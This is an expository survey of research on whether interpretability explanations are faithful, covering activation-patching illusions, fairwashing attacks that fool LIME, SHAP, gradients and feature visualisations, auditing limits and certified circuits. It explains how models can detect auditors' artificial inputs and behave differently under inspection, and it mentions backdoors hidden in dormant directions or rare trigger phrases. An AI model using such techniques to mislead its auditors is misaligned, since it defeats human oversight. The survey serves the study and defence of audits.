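*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that patching a network's activations along a direction v can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't store the concept along v. The direction may combine a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Variation in the disconnected part then causes the patch to change the dormant part, which changes the output.

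They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three internal values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. Only h3 carries x to the output. The table shows patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along h1 and h2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Along h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

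Both patches give the output for x = 5. But the first works through h2, which the network never uses, and leaves h3 unchanged.

To detect the illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove any disconnected part of the direction, meaning a part that can't affect later layers, and patch again. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect that the disconnected part was responsible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to h3, the direction that everyone agrees is right. Raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output the same, so part of the h3 direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test counts a good explanation as an illusion.

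The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so the test makes it look better than the right direction. This result depends on whether the tester rescales the stripped direction to its original length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this network both patches give 5 after rescaling, and the test flags neither direction as misleading.

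Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also report evidence from GPT-2 small in the conference version of the paper. They searched for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first, both in one multilayer perceptron (MLP) and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A fall of more than 100% in the table means the model now scores the other name higher on average.

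| What the patch replaced | Fall in preference for the original name | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, stripped | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, stripped | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP layer had a greater effect than replacing the whole layer, which is hard to explain if the layer passes on the names' order along that direction. In the residual stream, by contrast, most of the effect remained after the stripping.

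Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, so the result should not have misled anyone. They also point out that the preference can fall by about 50% when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Another experiment, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could succeed without representing anything general. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, which acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

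Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful patch does not prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. Their findings also help explain why editing a network's weights can change a fact it recalls even if the fact isn't stored in those weights. Wu and colleagues showed that the proposed test can reject a correct explanation, and that the evidence for illusions in real language models was weaker than it appeared. Neither group has a simple test that separates good directions from misleading ones.

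### Impossible states and rare ones

In a test of worst-case faithfulness, if no input in the set C could produce the state that the tester has created, the model's response to that state is no evidence of how it will behave in use. In the copying network, h2 is 0 for every x, so no user will ever see the effect of setting it to 2. The patch along h3 also creates an impossible state, because h1 and h3 are always equal in normal runs. The patch still shows that h3 affects the output, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between h1 and h3 will ever affect the output in use.

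A worst-case test needs to cover rare states that some input can produce. Suppose that, in the ablation example, one input in a million makes a equal to 0. The network then really produces the output of 10 seen under zero ablation. Resampling from a few thousand ordinary inputs would almost certainly miss this case, and the mean and optimal replacements would hardly change. Methods that keep a test close to ordinary data avoid misleading results, but they can also hide real failures.

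In a large network, it is often unclear whether an internal state is impossible or just rare. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if swapping its values between inputs from a given distribution hardly ever changes the output, even though setting it to some other value would. A backdoor could rely on a direction that is dormant on ordinary text. If an artificial patch causes a dangerous response, a tester should look for an input that produces the same internal state. Finding one would confirm the danger, but a failed search would not rule it out, because the search may have missed the trigger.

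## Models built to make an explanation misleading

Training does little to constrain a model's behaviour on off-manifold inputs, so explanations that depend on that behaviour can be wrong by accident. A model's owner can also choose that behaviour to make an explanation misleading. For example, a lender might have to show a regulator that its model ignores race, and might know which explanation software the regulator will run. If the software queries the model on records that no applicant would produce, the lender can build a model that ignores race on those records but discriminates against real applicants.

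### Recognising LIME's artificial inputs

LIME explains one prediction at a time with a local surrogate. To explain a model f's decision about an applicant x, the software takes these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x. For a table of records, add random noise to each feature separately.
2. Run f on every copy.
3. Give each copy x' a weight π(x'), which is larger the closer x' is to x.
4. Fit a linear model g that uses few features and keeps this sum small:

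Σ π(x') [ f(x') − g(x') ]²

The coefficients of g are the attribution scores. A common version of SHAP also fits a weighted linear model, but it replaces some of the applicant's values with background values instead of adding noise, and chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

Both kinds of alteration break the connections between features, so the copies don't look like real records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) by training a detector to tell real records from altered ones. Their model uses a biased classifier on records the detector labels as real and an unbiased one on the rest.

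They tested the attack on three datasets. For COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida) and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities), the biased classifier used only race, and the innocent one used an invented feature unrelated to race. For German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), the biased classifier used only gender, and the innocent one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the attack moved the top score away from race or gender, and how often the model still made the biased classifier's decision on real records it had not seen.

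| Dataset | LIME: top score moved | LIME: biased decision kept | SHAP: top score moved | SHAP: biased decision kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME results are hard to dispute, because race or gender alone determined every decision and LIME nearly always ranked another feature as most important. For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed the coefficient of race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient of the invented feature from 0 to 0.42.

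The evidence against SHAP is weaker. On Communities and Crime, the attack model's decisions differed from the biased classifier's for a quarter of real communities. If the innocent classifier agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, the model was using the innocent classifier for about half of the real communities, so SHAP was partly right to credit the invented feature. The attack also did worse when the innocent classifier combined two invented features, succeeding on 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of communities. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, and they tend to spread over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

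The attacker needed to know which method the auditor would use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The attacks worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed a setting of the targeted method, either the size of the neighbourhood for LIME or the number of background records for SHAP. An auditor could therefore benefit from keeping her choice of method secret, but only until the attacker builds a model that fools several methods.

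### Changing the gradient but not the decisions

Gradient methods do not need distant artificial inputs, because they measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. But most tiny changes also lead off the data manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate the problem with a lender whose model discriminates against women:

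score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), so anyone who looks at it can see that gender matters most. The lender now adds the tax each applicant pays as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income, then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, and the lender can add any multiple of it:

new score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender accounts for less than 0.1% of its total size.

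Anders and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any classifier. Suppose the data lie on a manifold with d dimensions, in a space with D features. For any target explanation, there is another classifier that has the same outputs on the manifold and satisfies

mean squared difference between its explanation and the target ≤ d / D

when all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The data determine the gradient only along the d directions of the manifold, and the owner can choose the rest. For small pictures of clothing, the researchers estimated the manifold with 30 dimensions, and each picture has 784 pixels, so the bound is about 0.04.

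The theorem gives no method for finding such a classifier, so they also trained some. They trained the networks to produce a picture of the number 42 as the explanation, whatever the image showed. The resulting explanations closely resembled that picture, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In practice, the manipulation did change a few decisions, lowering accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points on the clothing images and on handwritten digits, and by at most 0.94 points on CIFAR-10.

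### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

The proposed defence is to compute explanations only from the model's behaviour on the data manifold. Two models that agree on the manifold then get the same explanation, so an owner gains nothing by changing the model elsewhere.

For gradients, Anders and colleagues keep only the part that points along the manifold. In the lending example, income and tax can only change together, so the remaining part is about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both versions of the model, and gender is again the largest component. To test this defence, they trained networks to manipulate the restricted explanations directly, which was considerably harder than manipulating ordinary ones.

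An auditor has to estimate the manifold, which is difficult. For the images of digits and clothing, the researchers used each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. CIFAR-10 images don't have close enough neighbours, so the researchers trained networks to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four processors. They expect the manifold to be even harder to estimate for larger collections of photographs.

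For Shapley values, the corresponding defence is conditional filling. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* reports a test in which a network used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional value stayed about the same.

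The paper counts this as a success for conditional values, since the two networks treat men and women almost identically. But conditional values also assign importance to features that a model ignores, so a developer who honestly removed sex from a model could get the same result.

In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested a defence for LIME and SHAP on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. They replaced the crude alterations with records from generators that learn how features vary together (for example, that large houses usually have high prices). They also gave the attacker the same generators to train its detector, which made the test much more demanding. They report that LIME and SHAP became more robust, but that IME, an older method they had not altered, was the most robust. IME substitutes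 values from other records, which can produce unrealistic combinations, so realistic inputs can't be the only source of protection.

An auditor can also discard unrealistic inputs, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes. This requires a classifier that recognises them. The attacker uses the same tool, so the result may depend on whose classifier is better. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead tries to detect the owner's attack by looking for outputs that are anomalous given the input. It notes that relatively little work has been done on defending explanation methods. Newer proposals such as *SHLIME* (2025) still use Slack and colleagues' attack as a reference point.

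These defences face two further problems. The attacks tested so far classify each record separately, but a company could also notice thousands of near-copies of one applicant arriving together, however realistic each copy is. An owner can also hide bad behaviour on the manifold if it is rare there, such as an exception like the one in the 21-bit model or a language model backdoor triggered by an ordinary but uncommon phrase.

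### Misleading pictures of what a unit detects

Researchers use feature visualisation to explain what one unit of an image network responds to. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active. If the result looks like feathers, researchers may conclude that the unit detects feathers. But the picture is an off-manifold input, and a network can process it differently from a photograph.

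Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a standard network, Inception-V1, to do this. Let F be the activity of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A detector E gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, they add a unit

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. On a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

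The researchers could make the visualisation of every unit in the last layer show the wrong picture, even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector distinguished visualisations from photographs correctly 99.49% of the time. Another method needs no detector. Visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until activity exceeds anything seen on photographs. In one layer of another network, this gave all 512 units nearly the same picture without changing accuracy.

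In these networks, the picture does not show how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues examined the original Inception-V1 to see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. They measured how similar the activity caused by a class's visualisation was to the activity caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that.

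They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test supports, since a unit could respond to cats in both natural images and visualisations even if earlier layers processed the two differently. But the test is good evidence against using visualisations to work out the steps between a natural image and a unit's response.

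Better visualisations would not solve the problem, because at best they show which inputs make a unit most and least active. Someone who knows both inputs and the unit's activity on each could guess the midpoint of the two activities for every other input, and would be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

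### Checking explanations from outside

Customers often receive explanations from the company that made the decision, and that company can mislead them without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) chose a biased sample of background records to reduce the apparent importance of a sensitive feature without being detected.

A company can also choose a surrogate that makes its model look fairer than it is. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies surrogates that do this while keeping high average fidelity. Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A surrogate that approves 50 of the refused women and otherwise copies the model has 95% fidelity, but it shows a gap of 10 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates instead of 20. A surrogate with 90% fidelity could show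 no gap.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data an outside auditor needs to catch false explanations. The auditor sees n people drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the model inside it. It counts as bad if the rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the people in the region. The auditor has to estimate the share of bad explanations. The researchers preferred this measure to the average disagreement because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can have the same average.

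A company can easily write a rule that fits the one decision it is explaining. To test the rule, the auditor needs decisions about other people in the same region. If the region contains a share λ of the population, only about λn of the people she sees will be in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number she needs grows roughly in proportion to

1 / λ

where λ is the share in the smallest region. With too few people, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. If a region covers one applicant in a million, the auditor has to see about ten million applicants to find ten in that region.

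Regions can become this small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one data point in 19,683 with 10 features and one in about 69 trillion with 30.

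The result assumes the auditor can't choose the inputs. An auditor who could submit invented applicants could put as many as she liked in a region, but a model like Slack and colleagues' might recognise them as invented. The result also doesn't cover Shapley values, which have neither a region nor a local rule. For tables with few features, some methods produce regions large enough to audit. For complicated data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no way forward unless the auditor has more access to the model, such as to its parameters or training data. Even then, rules that match the model locally could mislead people in some other way.

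### Stability is not faithfulness

An explanation that changes when the input barely changes may accurately reflect an unstable model. Suppose a model returns the absolute value of x. A gradient explanation correctly gives a slope of −1 at x = −0.01 and +1 at x = 0.01, although the model's output is the same at both points. An explanation that always gave +1 would be stable but wrong for every negative x. Stable explanations can also be deceptive, as when LIME consistently gave the same false reason for decisions about COMPAS defendants.

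Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measure both the worst and the typical instability of explanations for image classifiers in *SAFARI*. They make small changes to an image that leave its label the same, and compute the correlation between the explanations before and after. For the worst case, they report the lowest correlation found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising changes. For the typical case, they report the share of random changes that bring the correlation below 0.4. This share can be tiny, so they estimate it in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do for rare outputs. The table gives averages over 100 images, with the shares averaged on a logarithmic scale.

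| Images | Training | Lowest correlation found | Share of changes below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 0.06 | 2% |
| | Adversarial | 0.21 | 4 in 10 trillion |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
| | Adversarial | 0.25 | Less than 1 in 10^43 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |
| | Adversarial | 0.55 | Less than 1 in 10^43 |

The three ordinary networks are about equally unstable in the worst case, but large changes in the explanation are over a million times more common for the digits than for the other images. However, the shares depend on the set-up. In another of the paper's tests, on ten CIFAR-10 images, the share was about 45%.

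Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after the most damaging small changes. It made the explanations much more stable, though it somewhat reduced accuracy. Because it changes the model and leaves the explanation method as it was, much of the instability must have come from the models. On CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm still found explanations with an average correlation of 0.25 after adversarial training, although random sampling would almost never find one below 0.4.

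These numbers compare one explanation with another, not with the model, so they don't measure faithfulness. Huang and colleagues also searched for small changes that flip the label but leave the explanation nearly the same. For the ordinary networks, they found correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. A stable explanation may omit whatever changed the decision, or the network may have used the same pixels to reach a different answer.

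## Guarantees that hold for every input in a region

A search for bad inputs, like the genetic algorithm in *SAFARI*, can miss the worst one. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that a property holds for every member of a stated set. Its value depends on the set and the property. Researchers have certified several properties that are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

### Rules for a single prediction

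The difference between "most inputs" and "all inputs" is easiest to see in explanations of one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction f(x) with a rule that lists a few of x's features and their values. The rule is an anchor if inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction:

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule ) ≥ τ

Here z is a randomly altered copy of x, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The software estimates the probability by querying the model. Among the rules that pass, it looks for one with high coverage, meaning that many inputs satisfy it.

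A sufficient reason for a model's prediction on an input x is a set of x's features such that every input in a stated set C that shares those features gets the same prediction as x. Researchers usually also want the set to be minimal, meaning that if any feature were dropped, some input in C would share the remaining features but get a different prediction.

The 21-bit model returns the first bit unless the other 20 match a pattern. Suppose an input starts with 1 and its second bit differs from the pattern, so the model returns 1. Two rules could explain this output.

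| Rule | Inputs covered | Covered inputs with output 1 | Anchor (τ = 0.95) | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | Half | 99.9999% | Yes | No |
| The first bit is 1 and the second bit differs from the pattern | A quarter | 100% | Yes | Yes |

A search for anchors would choose the first rule because it covers more inputs. An analyst can learn from the second rule that something besides the first bit matters, but she sees only one bit that breaks the pattern, not the whole pattern. For an input that contains the pattern, both kinds of rule must include all 21 bits. Leaving out any one bit makes the rule also cover an input with the opposite output, so only half the covered inputs would have the same output as the original input.

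A sufficient reason also depends on C. The earlier model with two features that are always equal in real data returns x1, but adds 4 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. If both features are 1 and C contains all four combinations, a sufficient reason must include both features. If C contains only the two real records, either feature alone is enough, because each determines the other.

Other local methods fit a simple model to f near one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, do this with different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. They also prove that no such method is best for every neighbourhood. Let G be the class of simple models, such as straight lines, and let

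d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of the error of g at x )

Let d(f, G) be the largest error of the best simple model in G when it has to cover every input. For any g in G, some neighbourhood contains an input where g's error is at least d(f, G), since otherwise g would beat the best model. Suppose f(x) = |x| for x between −1 and 1. The best single line over the whole range is the constant 0.5, whose error is never more than 0.5. The line g(x) = x is perfect for positive x but off by 2 at x = −1. An analyst therefore has to decide which neighbourhood matters before she can say which explanation is best.

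### The largest gap between two models

For a whole model, Wei and colleagues propose finding its largest gap from a reference model f₀ that people already trust:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D( f(x), f₀(x) )

D measures the distance between two outputs. The reference could be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a decision tree that engineers have checked, or the previous version of a recommendation system. The new model may have found a real pattern that the old one lacks, so the researchers treat a large gap as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. They care as much about which inputs produce the gap as about its size.

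If f₀ is a surrogate for f, the same formula measures the surrogate's worst-case faithfulness over C. In that case, a difference between their outputs can't be an improvement, because the surrogate is meant only to match f.

The maximum is easy to compute when both models are decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and gives the same output throughout a leaf, so it is enough to compare each pair of leaves that overlap somewhere in C. Suppose a lender's new tree gives a score of 0.1 to anyone with an income below $30,000. It gives other applicants 0.4 if their debt is above $20,000 and 0.9 otherwise. The trusted tree gives 0.3 to anyone whose debt is above $10,000 and 0.8 to everyone else.

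| Income | Debt | New score | Trusted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | Up to $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Below $30,000 | Above $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $30,000 or more | Up to $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $30,000 or more | $10,000 to $20,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $30,000 or more | Above $20,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Five comparisons cover every possible applicant, including kinds that no sample would contain. The largest gap is 0.7, for people with low incomes and little debt. If C left out incomes below $30,000, the largest gap would be 0.6.

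Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, are also tractable. If the features can vary independently within C, an analyst can add up the highest values of each function to get the model's maximum, and the lowest values to get its minimum. The largest gap between the model and a constant reference value must occur at one of these two extremes. If the reference is a tree, the analyst repeats the calculation within each leaf.

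Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation for ensembles of many trees, so Wei and colleagues compute bounds on it that tighten the longer the program runs. For functions made of several pieces, each with a limited rate of change, they use a search that guarantees a limit on how far its result falls below the maximum. They can also apply black-box search to neural networks, but leave methods designed for such networks to later work.

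Exact calculation therefore works mainly for models that people could read without a surrogate. Wei and colleagues see this as a reason to use such models, since their worst behaviour is easier to check. It doesn't help someone with a simple explanation of a complicated network, because they would have to maximize over the network as well.

### Circuits that match over a region

Neural network verifiers make some of these maximizations possible. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output. It calculates bounds on the outputs from the bounds on the inputs, and can split the region into smaller ones if the output bounds are too loose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits with guarantees.

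Their first guarantee concerns the inputs. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

| circuit's output on z − full network's output on z | ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is a tolerance. While the circuit runs, everything outside it stays at a constant value, which is zero in the experiments. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around a few known images, and within each neighbourhood every pixel can change by up to ε.

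A verifier normally examines one network, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. They then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. Suppose the network computes 2 × max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first term. For x between 0 and 1, both outputs range from 0 to 2, so bounding them separately would allow a difference of up to 2. With a shared input, the difference is max(0, x − 1), which is zero on that range. If the range extends to 1.5, the difference can reach 0.5, and the circuit would fail for δ = 0.4.

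To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still input-robust. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary check on a batch of three images, then used the verifier to test the resulting circuits. The table gives average sizes over at least 100 batches per dataset.

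| Dataset | Components in network | Size, ordinary check | Robust, ordinary check | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the procedure guarantees. The ordinary check took about 0.3 seconds or less. The percentages exclude cases in which the verifier timed out, which made up at most 5% per dataset.

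Most circuits that matched the network on three images therefore failed on some nearly identical image. On CIFAR-10, the altered images look almost the same as the originals. But the ordinary check was a weak baseline because it used no altered images. A circuit tested on thousands of random alterations might have done much better. A circuit also counts as not robust if it fails at a single point, so the percentages don't show how common failures are within a neighbourhood.

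The condition also doesn't guarantee that a certified circuit chooses the same class as the full network. For the three classification datasets, it compares only the correct class's score, with a tolerance of 2 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the other classes' scores can differ by any amount. In another test on MNIST, the researchers required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the certified circuits were more than twice as large, with 12.0 neurons instead of 5.2.

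Larger regions require larger circuits. On MNIST, certified circuits kept an average of 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons when ε was 0.005 and 28.8 when it was 0.05. No ordinary circuit was robust at 0.05, but the certified circuits hardly simplified the network at that size, which made them less useful as explanations.

### Guarantees about the rest of the network

The second guarantee addresses the choice of replacement values in ablation. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a known input x stays within δ of the full network's, whatever activity the components outside the circuit take from inputs in Z:

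| circuit's output on x with outside activity a − full network's output on x | ≤ δ for every a that some z in Z produces

For this test, the researchers join two networks with separate inputs. The first processes z and passes the activity of its components outside the circuit to the second, which runs the circuit on x. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of circuits found by zero ablation passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found by mean ablation. The CIFAR-10 figures exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

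In the experiments, Z is a small neighbourhood of x, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly their usual activity. This makes the test much milder than resample ablation, which takes their activity from a different input. If the neighbourhood contained only x, even an empty circuit would pass, because no component's activity would change. On MNIST, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2 as ε rose from 0.005 to 0.05.

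Even a guarantee that covers every possible input doesn't identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives two bits, x1 and x2, and has six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x2 |
| 2 and 3 | x1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | 0 |

The network returns 1 if an odd number of components equal 1, which makes its output equal to x2. Component 1 alone gives the right output on all four inputs, and so do components 2 and 4 together. Both circuits have perfect worst-case faithfulness to the output, but they describe different computations, like the two sorting programs.

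In the same network, removing one component at a time can stop too early. A circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 is faithful, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which is faithful alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that their procedure avoids this problem if it certifies both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. First, the region for the outside activity must include the region for the inputs. Second, any activities that different components can produce on separate inputs must also be able to occur together on one input. The second condition is hard to meet because all the components in a real network respond to the same input.

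### Stability of the selected components

A different kind of certificate covers changes to the dataset used to find a circuit. Adding or removing a few examples can change which components a discovery method selects. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, limit this effect with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
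2. Run the discovery method on the examples that remain, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if it is selected in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. Exclude it if it is left out in more than that share.
5. Abstain on the other components, which also stay out of the circuit.

The result holds for up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

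r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from how often the edited examples disappear. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the discovery method then sees the same examples as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. A component that had more than a share τ keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

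and solving for r gives the formula. With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9, r is 5. Five edits can lower a component's share from 95% to about 54%, but six could lower it to 48%.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged after such edits, but they prove only that no certified component loses its majority. Suppose the discovery method selects a component every time except when one particular new photograph is present. If someone adds that photograph to the dataset and the deletion rate is 0.9, the photograph survives in a tenth of the runs, so the component's share falls to 90%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the procedure would abstain and the circuit would lose the component.

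More importantly, the certificate covers which components the method selects, not whether the circuit matches the model. A method that always selected the first ten components, whatever the data, would be certified as stable for any number of edits.

This distinction matters for the tests on shifted data. For each of 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, Anani and colleagues found a circuit, with a guarantee against one edit, in the image network ResNet-101. They then set everything outside the circuit to zero and measured how often the network still named the right class. One test set, OOD-CV, covers only six of the classes. The table gives the best accuracy across circuit sizes for each test set.

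| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits classify 94% of images correctly and the full model 7%, so the two must disagree on at least 87%. Ordinary circuits must disagree with the model on at least 53%. The certified circuits are therefore extremely poor explanations of what the model does with these photographs. The circuit for indirect object identification that outperformed GPT-2 small on new prompts had the same problem to a lesser degree.

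High accuracy is also easier to reach than it looks from the table, because the researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. They take the results as evidence that certification keeps the components that represent the concept and drops misleading ones. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the dropped neurons responded mostly to things such as hands and wrists. The remaining circuit may describe the concept well, but if the full model uses the dropped neurons, an explanation of why it misclassifies a watch has to include them.

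On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones with 2% to 80% fewer connections. Some had guarantees against up to 59 edits to a dataset of only 100 prompts. Guarantees that large require a deletion rate of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. About three quarters of the runs would have one prompt or none, so the votes mostly reflect what the method selects with almost no data.

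The procedure is fast because its runs can share most of their calculations. Certifying a ResNet-101 circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for finding an ordinary one. The procedure also works on much larger networks than the verifier can handle.

### Proofs that an explanation shortens

An explanation can also make it easier to prove how well a model performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation by the proof it makes possible. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger conclusion, or both.

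They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. A few other parts of the network have little effect.

Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design,

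b ≤ average accuracy over all inputs

Trying all 64^4 (16,777,216) inputs gives the exact accuracy, but the calculation is long, and the explanation provides ways to shorten it. For a network with one attention head, the researchers prove that they need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The network is right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on every such simpler sequence built from those numbers with the same largest and last number. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third.

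| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without combining related parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how the proof handles parts of the network that depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their total is always 0. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 from the first and −10 from the second, so it can only guarantee that the total is at least −10. An analyst who knows that both parts depend on y can combine them first and get the exact total of 0.

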